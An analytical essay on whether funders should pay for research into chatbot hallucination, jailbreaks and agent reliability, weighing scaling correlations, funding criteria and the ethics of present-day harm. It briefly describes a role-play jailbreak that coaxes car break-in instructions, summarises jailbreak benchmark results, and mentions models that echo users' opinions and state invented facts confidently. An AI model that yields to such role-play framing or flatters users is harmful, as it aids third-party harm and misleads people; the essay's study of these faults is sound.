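# Present-day harm as a reason to fund AI safety work that larger models may make unnecessary

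## Hallucination, jailbreaks and reliability, and the advice to leave some problems to larger models

Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or disempowers very many people, and deals mostly with systems that nobody has built yet. Some concerns faults in the chatbots and AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks, such as booking a flight) that people use today. Hallucination, jailbreaks and poor reliability are among the best known of these faults.

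Suppose a university group asks a foundation for two years of salaries to reduce hallucination in language models. The group is competent and the problem is real. But next year's models may hallucinate less anyway, because the companies that build them keep adding scale through more training compute, more data and larger models, with the general gains in capability that follow. In that case the foundation will have paid for an improvement that would have happened without its money. Some safety researchers therefore advise leaving alone the problems that larger models will probably solve, and spending the money on problems that will remain. The usual reply is that the faults hurt people now. That reply is needed only for the faults the advice covers, and there are fewer of these than it first appears.

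### The three problems

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, but none had the title or the year right.

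Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a stranger's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. These models also seldom signal that they are guessing. *Wrong with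 Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers from five open-weight models carried no hedge.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a parked car, but write the instructions as dialogue when the same person asks for a scene in a novel where a retired thief teaches an apprentice step by step.

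Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions, as distinct from its best or average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice. The paper scores this kind of consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent gets a given task right, and then averages over tasks. An agent that gets every task right 60% of the time scores 0.04 out of 1, while one that always gets the same 60% of tasks right and always fails the rest scores 1. Both have the same average accuracy, but the airline can tolerate the second agent because it can find out which requests to send to a human.

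For the plain question of how often a system fails, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 the chance of failure is 0.1, and k = 1. With p = 0.9999 it is 0.0001, and k = 4. Each further nine divides the number of failures by ten. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, it makes about 1,000 mistakes a day at one nine and about one at four nines. This improvement is easier to see in k than in percentages. A step from 99.9% to 99.99% is barely visible on a chart of accuracy, but it removes nine out of every ten failures.

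It counts all failures alike, whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, describes agents whose failures are mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. It also doesn't account for whether anyone can see a failure coming. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that in many settings the remaining risk is acceptable once a system is reliable enough, but that this is never true of existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, because nobody gets a second try. This distinction is useful to funders of present-day work because refund agents belong to the ordinary settings, so work on them can at some point be finished.

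### The study behind the advice

The best-known version of this advice is in *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent. Safetywashing is their word for passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To find where that could happen, they measured how closely scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general ability.

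They took 26 open-weight chat models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. They collected the models' scores on twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. Then they ran a principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variance between the chat models. A model that is good at one of these tests therefore tends to be good at the rest, and a single number can describe most of the difference between models. A model's capabilities score is its position along this component.

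Next they flipped the safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety scores and capabilities scores. This capability correlation compares how the models rank on each. It ranges from 100%, when the more capable model is always the safer one, to −100%, when the order is exactly reversed. As examples of high correlations, Ren and colleagues point out that the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that the general benchmarks they used correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low.

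| Safety test | What a high score means | Capability correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration by Brier score | Stated probabilities are close to outcomes | 95.5%* |
| Calibration by RMS error | Stated confidence matches the actual rate of success | 20.1%* |
| Jailbreaks, computed suffixes (GCG) | The attack fails | −28.4% |
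| Jailbreaks, human-written templates | The attack fails | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks, written by an attacking model (TAP) | The attack fails | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |

*Correlation with accuracy on MMLU instead of the capabilities score.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Its scores have an 81.2% correlation with general ability, about as high as the correlation between the two college entrance exams. Their correlation with training compute is 83.1%, so a developer can improve a TruthfulQA score simply by training a bigger model.

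The two calibration figures are consistent because they measure different things. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The root-mean-square (RMS) error measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The Brier score adds a second term to the square of that gap, and this term shrinks as answers get more accurate, whatever happens to calibration. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the extra term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the second gets a much better Brier score only because it is more accurate. The Brier score therefore mostly tracks scale, while RMS error mostly does not, although both are reported as "calibration".

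The three jailbreak correlations support the claim that scale was not fixing jailbreaks in this group of models. All three are negative, but they are weak evidence that the more capable chat models were somewhat easier to break. With 26 models, chance alone would produce correlations between about -39% and 39% 95% of the time, and eight of the models come from a single family, Qwen-1.5, so the 26 results are not fully independent. The negative correlation for sycophancy is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

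Ren and colleagues present the resulting recommendation as a "bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that methods tuned to a fixed amount of compute keep losing to methods that make use of more of it. Applied to safety, the lesson is to work on flaws that will emerge or remain in future models and to "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling". The accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, says more bluntly that properties that rise with capability should be left to capabilities researchers. One reason it gives is that if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, the compute set aside for safety in that period may be small and should not go to goals that amount to making models smarter.

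The recommendation also holds that the best safety technique ties a safety property to scale, so that every later model gets the property automatically. Once developers have widely adopted such a technique, researchers can move on. So the advice does not count against every grant for a problem that scale will one day solve, because someone may first have to do the work that lets scale solve it.

### What a correlation can and cannot show a funder

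An important caveat in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* is that the correlations change between generations of models. According to a footnote, TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models than it did by 2024, and sycophancy may also become more closely tied to scale. The paper recommends that developers reassess the correlations regularly as training methods change. The 26 models in the study are now at least two years old, so a funder considering whether to turn down a proposal in late 2026 should treat their results as a starting point and look for newer ones first.

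A reader commenting on the post raised a different objection. Newer models are more capable, but they have also had more safety work put into them, so safety scores may rise with capability because developers kept paying for safety. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and called them a practical starting point for researchers and funders. The distinction matters a lot to a funder, because predicting that scale will fix a problem means predicting that it will be fixed even if everybody stops working on it, not that someone else will pay to fix it.

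Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 69.7%, so most of that relationship seems to come from scale and not from extra safety training. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, correlated negatively with capability, at −61.5% to −79.2% across the same three attacks. This is presumably because a model with no training in refusal just answers, and a more capable one gives a more usable answer. If that reading is right, whatever resistance the chat models had came from work that developers chose to do.

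A rank correlation also doesn't measure how good the best model is. If the top model of the 26 got a third of the questions wrong, and each model below it did slightly worse than the one above, the correlation would be 100% even though the problem was nowhere near solved. The figure shows the direction of the trend but not when the problem will be solved, which determines whether a two-year grant comes too late.

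### How much of each problem the advice covers

The figures from Ren and colleagues support the advice for only part of hallucination research. It applies to avoiding popular misconceptions and to spotting hallucinations in dialogue, where the correlation with capability on a benchmark called HaluEval was about 89%. On the same benchmark, the correlation was 34.2% for document summaries and 18.4% for question answering, both low by the study's standard. The study nevertheless concludes that hallucination as a whole tends to fall as capability rises. The averages support that conclusion, but funders pay for work on specific problems, where the correlation may be much lower. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the correlation also depends on the scoring, at 32.8% for truth alone and 72.9% for answers that are both true and informative. A weak model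 can stay truthful by declining to comment, while larger models are better at being truthful and useful at once.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already made roughly this distinction. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two because the whole field is already trying to improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that as long as tests reward guessing, a developer can improve a model's accuracy without making it more likely to express uncertainty. A proposal with "reducing hallucination" in its title may aim to teach models more facts or to teach them to abstain. The advice to leave some problems to larger models applies to the first aim but mostly not to the second.

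The post states that resistance to jailbreaks is not strongly correlated with capability, so by its own logic jailbreak research should be funded rather than left to larger models. Newer models have not clearly changed this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with 50 forbidden requests, using three published jailbreak templates. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and safety was +0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across an enlarged set of 41, it was +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. These correlations are not negative, as the 2024 one was, but the attacks, the models and the measure of capability all differ, so the two studies should not be read as a trend. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to the next, as one would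 expect if resistance depends on what a company does about it, although the study cannot establish the cause.

Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every request made with a single well-known role-play template. This result favours waiting, since it shows that old attacks can stop working. But a research grant would normally address adaptive attacks, in which the attacker invents new methods. The weak link between capability and safety also appears outside jailbreaks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents misuse dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality as users rate it.

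Ren and colleagues did not test reliability, at least not in the sense of repeated runs. The best evidence is from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task, and also with reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on open-ended research tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, but consistency between runs barely did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and does not always use the same one.

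Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that enough capability would make reliability research redundant, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They accept this in the limit, but answer that current models are far from it and will stay far from it as researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This answer works for the hardest tasks, but less well for a fixed job. Airline refunds do not get harder each year, and if accuracy on them climbs towards 100%, consistency will have to follow. The paper's evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks, with a single software setup for each. It is good reason to doubt that reliability automatically keeps up with capability, but weaker reason to think that reliability will continue to lag.

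### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Whether scale will solve a problem is one of several considerations for funders in this field, who commonly sort problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the amount of risk that would go away if researchers made substantial progress on a problem. Tractability is the amount of progress that additional resources would likely bring, and it tends to be higher where benchmarks exist and researchers are already improving on them. Neglectedness is the extent to which a problem is relatively underexplored, which for a funder means how little money and effort it gets compared with what could be usefully spent on it. All three apply at the margin, so one more grant may add little to an important problem that many people already work on.

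On what makes a problem likely to be neglected, they offer a list. A problem qualifies if it

- concerns human values that the pursuit of economic preferences passes over, such as meaning or equality;
- lies outside the skills of most researchers;
- mainly helps with rare events of very large consequence;
- involves diffuse externalities, meaning costs spread thinly over people who had no part in the transaction;
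- mainly concerns the far future; or
- does not seem respectable or serious.

Hallucination does poorly on this list because it happens daily, it annoys paying customers, and researchers can study it without risking their reputations. Jailbreaks do a little better, because the victim is often a third party and not the customer. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper includes rough ratings of research areas, each out of three. Adversarial robustness, the wider field that includes jailbreak research, still gets only one for neglectedness, after three for importance and two for tractability. Making a model's uncertainty readable and calibrated gets two for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. Honest AI, which means finding out what a model holds to be true and getting it to output only that, gets three, two and three.

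So the two tests can disagree. Jailbreak research passes the test in *Safetywashing*, since scale does not solve the problem, but does badly on neglectedness, since many people already work on it. A high correlation with capabilities in effect predicts low neglectedness, because the whole industry will work on the problem whether it means to or not. A low correlation rules out only this unintended help. Companies and other funders may still be working on the problem deliberately.

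Hendrycks and Mazeika made these ratings in 2022 and expected them to change. The ratings also depend on a definition of importance that a funder may not share. In their guide to existential risk, a problem is more important if it bears on many of the ways humanity could permanently lose its future. An invented court case matters very little by that definition. A funder who wants to support work on hallucination because of the people it misleads this year needs a definition that counts harm to them.

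## The argument from present harm, stated so that it can be tested

A funder who counts the harm that chatbots do to people this year has a reason to look at hallucination research, but not yet a reason to pay for it. It takes several steps to get from "AI is hurting people" to "this is a good grant", and it is easy to skip some of them. Written out for work on hallucination, jailbreaks or reliability, the argument has four premises:

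1. AI systems already in use harm people through these faults.
2. A fix that comes later does not undo harm already done.
3. Research funded now can reduce the harm in the meantime.
4. The reduction is worth its cost, compared with other uses of the money.

### Which premises carry the dispute

Present-day harm means injury, loss or violation of rights caused by AI systems already in use. Hardly anyone denies that it exists, but it is less clear how much of it comes from these three faults. The harms listed in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Better language models would prevent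 little of this. Wrongful arrests involving AI have mostly followed bad matches by face recognition software, and people can make deepfakes without a jailbreak by using an open-weight model that was never trained to refuse. Defamation is more relevant, since a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person has hallucinated. A funder therefore can't count all the harm that AI does in favour of a grant on hallucination.

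Present harm supports a grant only if the same fault will still be harming people when the results arrive. A later fix does not undo earlier harm, whether it comes from a better model or from research funded today. If a court has fined someone for citing an invented case, the fine stands either way. The grant also cannot prevent harm that happens while the researchers are still working. A two-year project whose results reach users in the third year does nothing for people hurt in the first two.

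Most of the technical dispute is about whether research funded now can reduce harm in the meantime. For that to happen, researchers have to find a fix that works, and companies have to build it into products, before larger models or the companies' own staff would have solved the problem. The fix also has to reduce harm, not just improve benchmark scores. The correlations that Ren and colleagues measured bear only on whether larger models would solve the problem first.

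The dispute over catastrophic risk becomes relevant when we consider cost. In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that the popular picture of two camps, one worried about social harms and the other about rogue AI, is a caricature. But they find real differences, two of which matter to a funder. People disagree about how likely it is that someone will build AI that nobody can control. They also disagree about values. Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, including to future generations, while prioritarians and egalitarians give more weight to people who are badly off or who carry an unfair share of the burdens.

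Both disagreements affect only the comparison with other uses of the money. Someone who sees no chance of uncontrollable AI still has to show that a hallucination grant would work and that it would do more good than, say, buying mosquito nets, which also help people now.

### Three strengths of conclusion

People who argue from present-day harm reach different conclusions. Some conclude only that the harms matter, others that some AI safety money should go to reducing them, and others that they should take priority over catastrophic risk.

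Both sides agree that the harms matter. Bristow and colleagues find that the two supposed camps want to address the causes of algorithmic harm and support many of the same policies. A funder who leaves some problems to larger models can also care about the people a chatbot misleads, while expecting next year's model to stop misleading them. Showing that hallucinations hurt people therefore gives funders no reason to change their budgets.

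Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the most careful case for spending some safety money on present-day harm. They argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, whether the harm is large or small, present or future. Funders would then judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, and would consider projects that aren't meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Work on catastrophic risk would lose its automatic priority, they say, but would still come first wherever it prevented more harm, though they doubt that it would. Hallucination research would not be guaranteed funding under this rule. A project on a problem that larger models will solve next year prevents little harm, so it does badly by their test as well as by the one in *Safetywashing*.

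Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, expressed a similar view in an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that a thousand other things also need attention. His examples were mainly jobs and schools.

Other researchers object to dividing AI ethics from AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both fields. They used a language model to score how the 3,536 papers with an available full text deal with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were openly hostile. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement,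 so a routine jailbreak paper presumably counts as disengaged even if its authors have no objection to the other field. The result suggests that researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other and seldom fight. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a similar split in a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers. Both papers recommend more joint work, but a funder would still have to decide how to divide a budget.

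The view that present-day harms should come first gained prominence in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely. They argue that AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repairs, and that each step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to intervene. They accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but write that it "should not be prioritized over many other real and present risks".

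*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, based its argument more on timing. It advised policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, because there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That reason no longer holds, since AI agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The commentary also held that developers will eventually have to deal with existential risk, so by its own reasoning the case for delay is now much weaker.

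For the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, the main issue is rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any wrong done to people alive today. They write that "our attention belongs" on the work of protecting rights and holding companies to account.

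In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna go furthest, calling existing harms the real threat, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Bender's view had not softened by 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted Bender describing AI companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also complains that the safety work funded by people who fear extinction has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. This is a fair point about tractability, but hallucination research has not produced a complete solution either.

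Even if these critics are right about catastrophic risk, it doesn't follow that hallucination research should get the money. Bender and Hanna ask for policy based on research into harms, including social science. AlgorithmWatch lists rights assessments, investigative journalism and studies of how chatbots handle elections. A foundation could agree with all of them and spend its whole budget on work like this, without funding any attempt to improve a model.

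### Moral grounds other than the size of the benefit

Some supporters would say that people whom AI harms now have a special claim, even if the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. One possible reason is that they are identifiable. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that many strangers would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, but few would give on hearing that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die. Some philosophers think this preference for identifiable people is morally justified. In a debate about AIDS spending in Africa, for example, some argued for treating people who were already sick even if prevention would save more lives. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, examines the main arguments for giving identified people priority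 and finds them unconvincing.

Who is right hardly matters for a research grant. We can name some of the people hallucinations have already hurt, but the grant would help future users whom nobody can name yet. Even afterwards, nobody could say which users the fix had protected, just as nobody can say who would have died without a mass vaccination. This research is prevention, and *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes the preference for identified people as favouring treatment over prevention. A funder who cares most about known victims would help them more by paying for their lawyers than by funding research.

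Fairness to people who did not choose the risk is a better reason. A subscriber who asks a chatbot for legal advice chose to use it, but the opponent who has to answer a precedent the chatbot invented did not, and neither did someone whose car a thief breaks into with instructions from a jailbroken model. A funder could reasonably give more weight to harm to these third parties than to the same harm to a customer, which would favour jailbreak research somewhat over hallucination research. But this gives little reason to put present-day harms ahead of catastrophic ones, because almost nobody chose the risk of catastrophe either.

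Müller and Spielkamp make the stronger claim that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. In a note they add that this holds if rights are "side-constraints", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Under such a limit, a company may not sell a product that violates people's rights, however useful it is. But the limit does not determine which of two worthwhile projects a foundation should support, because the foundation violates nobody's rights by choosing one over the other.

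A deployer, the company that puts a model in front of users, also has a duty to correct the harm its model does. If an airline's AI agent wrongly denies a refund, the airline should put that right, even though human extinction would be worse. This duty gives a company a strong reason to spend its own safety budget on fixing present faults. But it does not by itself give a philanthropist a reason to fund that work and, if anything, suggests that the company should pay for it.

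Philosophers have long argued about what others should do when the responsible party fails to act. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, imagines two adults beside a pond in which two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save one child, but one of them does nothing. Peter Singer's view implies that the other should save both. L. J. Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller object that a principle like Singer's unfairly makes conscientious people do other people's share. Finley argues that the willing adult must do at least some of the other's share, but that the adult who does nothing remains responsible and has wronged the rescuer as well as the child.

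If Finley is right, a foundation may have a reason to pay for a fix that a company owes its users. The reason is that people still need help, so it disappears if the company would have acted anyway. Cohen also worried that people who know others will do their share for them will be tempted to let them. Finley replies that they would still be doing wrong, but takes no position on whether they would be tempted. A funder has to consider that question, because a company that expects foundations to pay for reliability research may do less of its own. It may be cheaper to make the company pay for the fix, for example by funding independent tests or lawsuits.

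A preference for well-evidenced benefits is easier to turn into a funding rule. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains why that organisation, which recommends charities, generally prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. For the same reason, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. GiveWell's method starts with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a donation before seeing the estimate. It then averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that a shakier estimate counts for less. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone estimates a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is then

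X / (X² + 1).

If the uncertainty grows along with the estimate, a larger estimate counts for less. An estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01.

GiveWell wants evidence that a donation does good, and proving that a harm exists doesn't show that a particular project will reduce it. Its standard therefore doesn't favour work on present-day harm just because invented court cases are on record and human extinction is not. One of GiveWell's examples compares ruining a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child with giving the $1,000 to medical research, on a wild guess that this would save two lives. GiveWell would save the child. A grant to a university group with a new idea about hallucination is more like the medical research.

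Present-day work gets quicker feedback. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that exist. Work aimed at future systems also depends on the assumption that lessons from present ones will carry over. However, much research on catastrophic risk also uses experiments on present models. And companies replace their models so often that a fix for hallucination will bring only a brief benefit unless it carries over to the next model too.

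### A formula for the benefit

Whichever of these grounds a funder accepts, it still needs to estimate how much harm a grant would prevent. The benefit B is

B = a × r × ∫ H(t) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₀,

where

- H(t) is the harm per year at time t without the grant;
- a is the share of use that the fix reaches;
- r is the share of harm that the fix removes there;
- t₁ is the date the fix takes effect; and
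- t₀ is the date the same fix would have come anyway, from general progress or from anyone's targeted work, whichever is earlier.

The integral adds up the harm that would otherwise occur between the two dates, a period called the benefit window. If t₁ is later than t₀, there is no window, and B is zero no matter how serious the harm is or how good the research is. The integral starts at t₁, so it excludes harm on the day the foundation signs the grant.

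If harm stays level at H per year, the formula reduces to B = a × r × H × (t₀ − t₁). Harm will rarely stay level, because growing use increases it and better models reduce it. A funder can also include the fairness argument in H by giving extra weight to harm to third parties or to people who are already badly off.

The share a is small if only one company adopts the fix, or if most of the harm comes from copies of open-weight models that people already run. The share r measures harm, not errors, so a technique that removes nine out of ten false statements can still have a low r if the remaining tenth includes the ones people act on. Treating r as constant is a simplification, because general progress may gradually remove the same errors the fix would have.

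Capability correlations help estimate only the part of t₀ that depends on general progress, so a low correlation allows for a long benefit window but doesn't make one likely.

B is only the harm prevented during the window. To decide whether to make the grant, a funder has to weigh B against the cost and compare the result with what the same money would do elsewhere. Any help the research might give with later safety problems is a separate benefit and needs its own evidence.

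Nobody knows t₁ or t₀ in advance, and calculating B from the best guess for each can mislead. Suppose a group is equally likely to finish a year before the fix would have come anyway or a year after. The average gap is zero, which would make B zero. But the group has an even chance of producing a full year's benefit, and B can't fall below zero. A funder should therefore calculate B for each plausible pair of dates and average the results.

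This correction raises the estimate, but GiveWell gives a reason to lower it again. A formula whose inputs are mostly guesses can produce a large number that little evidence supports, and this formula multiplies its guesses together. The less a funder has measured a, r, H and the two dates, the closer it should move B to what similar grants have achieved.

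## Measuring the harm that current systems do

To calculate B, a funder first needs a figure for H, the harm per year without the grant. No official statistic covers hallucinations, jailbreaks or unreliable answers, so the funder has to build the figure from parts. Most of the published evidence measures only one of those parts but is easy to mistake for a measure of H.

### What goes into the estimate

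For one kind of use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, the estimate is

H = N × (f × s × L − b),

where

- N is the number of uses per year;
- f is the failure rate, the share of uses in which the system makes the error in question;
- s is the share of failures that cause somebody a loss;
- L is the average size of the loss when there is one; and
- b is the average loss per use that would have happened anyway, if the person had used a search engine or nothing at all.

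Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how to vote. If 6% of the answers contain an error that could make someone lose their vote, and one in fifty of the people misled does lose it, 1,200 people lose their votes. Some of them would also have gone wrong with a search engine, by landing on an old page or misreading a form. If 700 people would have lost their votes that way, H is 500 votes. The one in fifty is the least certain number, because nobody knows how many misled people find out the right answer in time. If it is one in 500, only 120 people lose their votes with the chatbot, and people are better off using it than a search engine.

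A chatbot can make many mistakes and still add no harm, if people would have made just as many without it. Better research might then make the chatbot better than a search engine, which would be good for its users. That is a reason to want a better product, which companies already try to sell, but it isn't evidence that AI is hurting people.

A funder should also estimate H separately for medicine, elections and other uses, because L is an average over losses of very different sizes. If 999 losses in 1,000 are a wasted hour and the other is a death, the death accounts for nearly all of the harm, and a study of 300 cases will probably miss it. The results do not have to be in the same unit. There is no agreed price for a lost vote, so it is more honest to report 500 lost votes than to convert them into dollars at a made-up rate.

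### Incident counts and benchmarks

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Before 2022, the yearly count was always under 100.

The AI Incident Database's counts depend on press attention. Human editors review each submission, drawing on journalists and academics, and Stanford HAI notes that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. A chatbot that wastes ten minutes of a million people's time is less likely to make the news than one that insults a celebrity. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database logged in all of 2025. Both counts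 are rising steeply, but the gap between them comes from how they collect cases rather than how much harm there is.

Neither count includes N, the number of uses. If uses doubled while incidents rose by 55%, there were fewer incidents per use. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, a less dramatic result than the databases show. But among organisations that had any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

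The totals also mix very different things. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 in detail: xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company had relaxed its filters, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from fans, and scammers cloned the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. None of these is a clear case of hallucination, jailbreaking or poor reliability. A funder would have to read the database's entries and pick out the relevant ones before using it.

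Benchmarks measure f only for the questions they contain, and "hallucination rate" can mean different things. A leaderboard from the company Vectara measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles, and the rates for its top 15 models range from 1.8% to 5.4%. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, the rates for 26 models range from 22% to 94%. The second test is harder, and it calculates the rate differently, by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 36 wrong and declines to answer 4 has a hallucination rate of 90%, although only 36% of its responses were false. Using 90% as f in the formula would make the estimate of harm 2.5 times too high.

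Even a perfectly chosen benchmark leaves out s and L. It scores an invented middle name in a biography the same as an invented drug dose. Companies are also hard to compare because developers seldom publish results on shared safety benchmarks. Of seven leading models that Stanford HAI compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine such tests.

### Medical advice

The best evidence on any of these harms comes from a randomised trial that Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They asked members of the public to work through medical scenarios that doctors had written. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see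 a GP or call an ambulance.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3%. Members of the public using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

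The researchers then read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that slightly different questions could produce very different answers, and that people struggled to separate good advice from bad when they got both at once.

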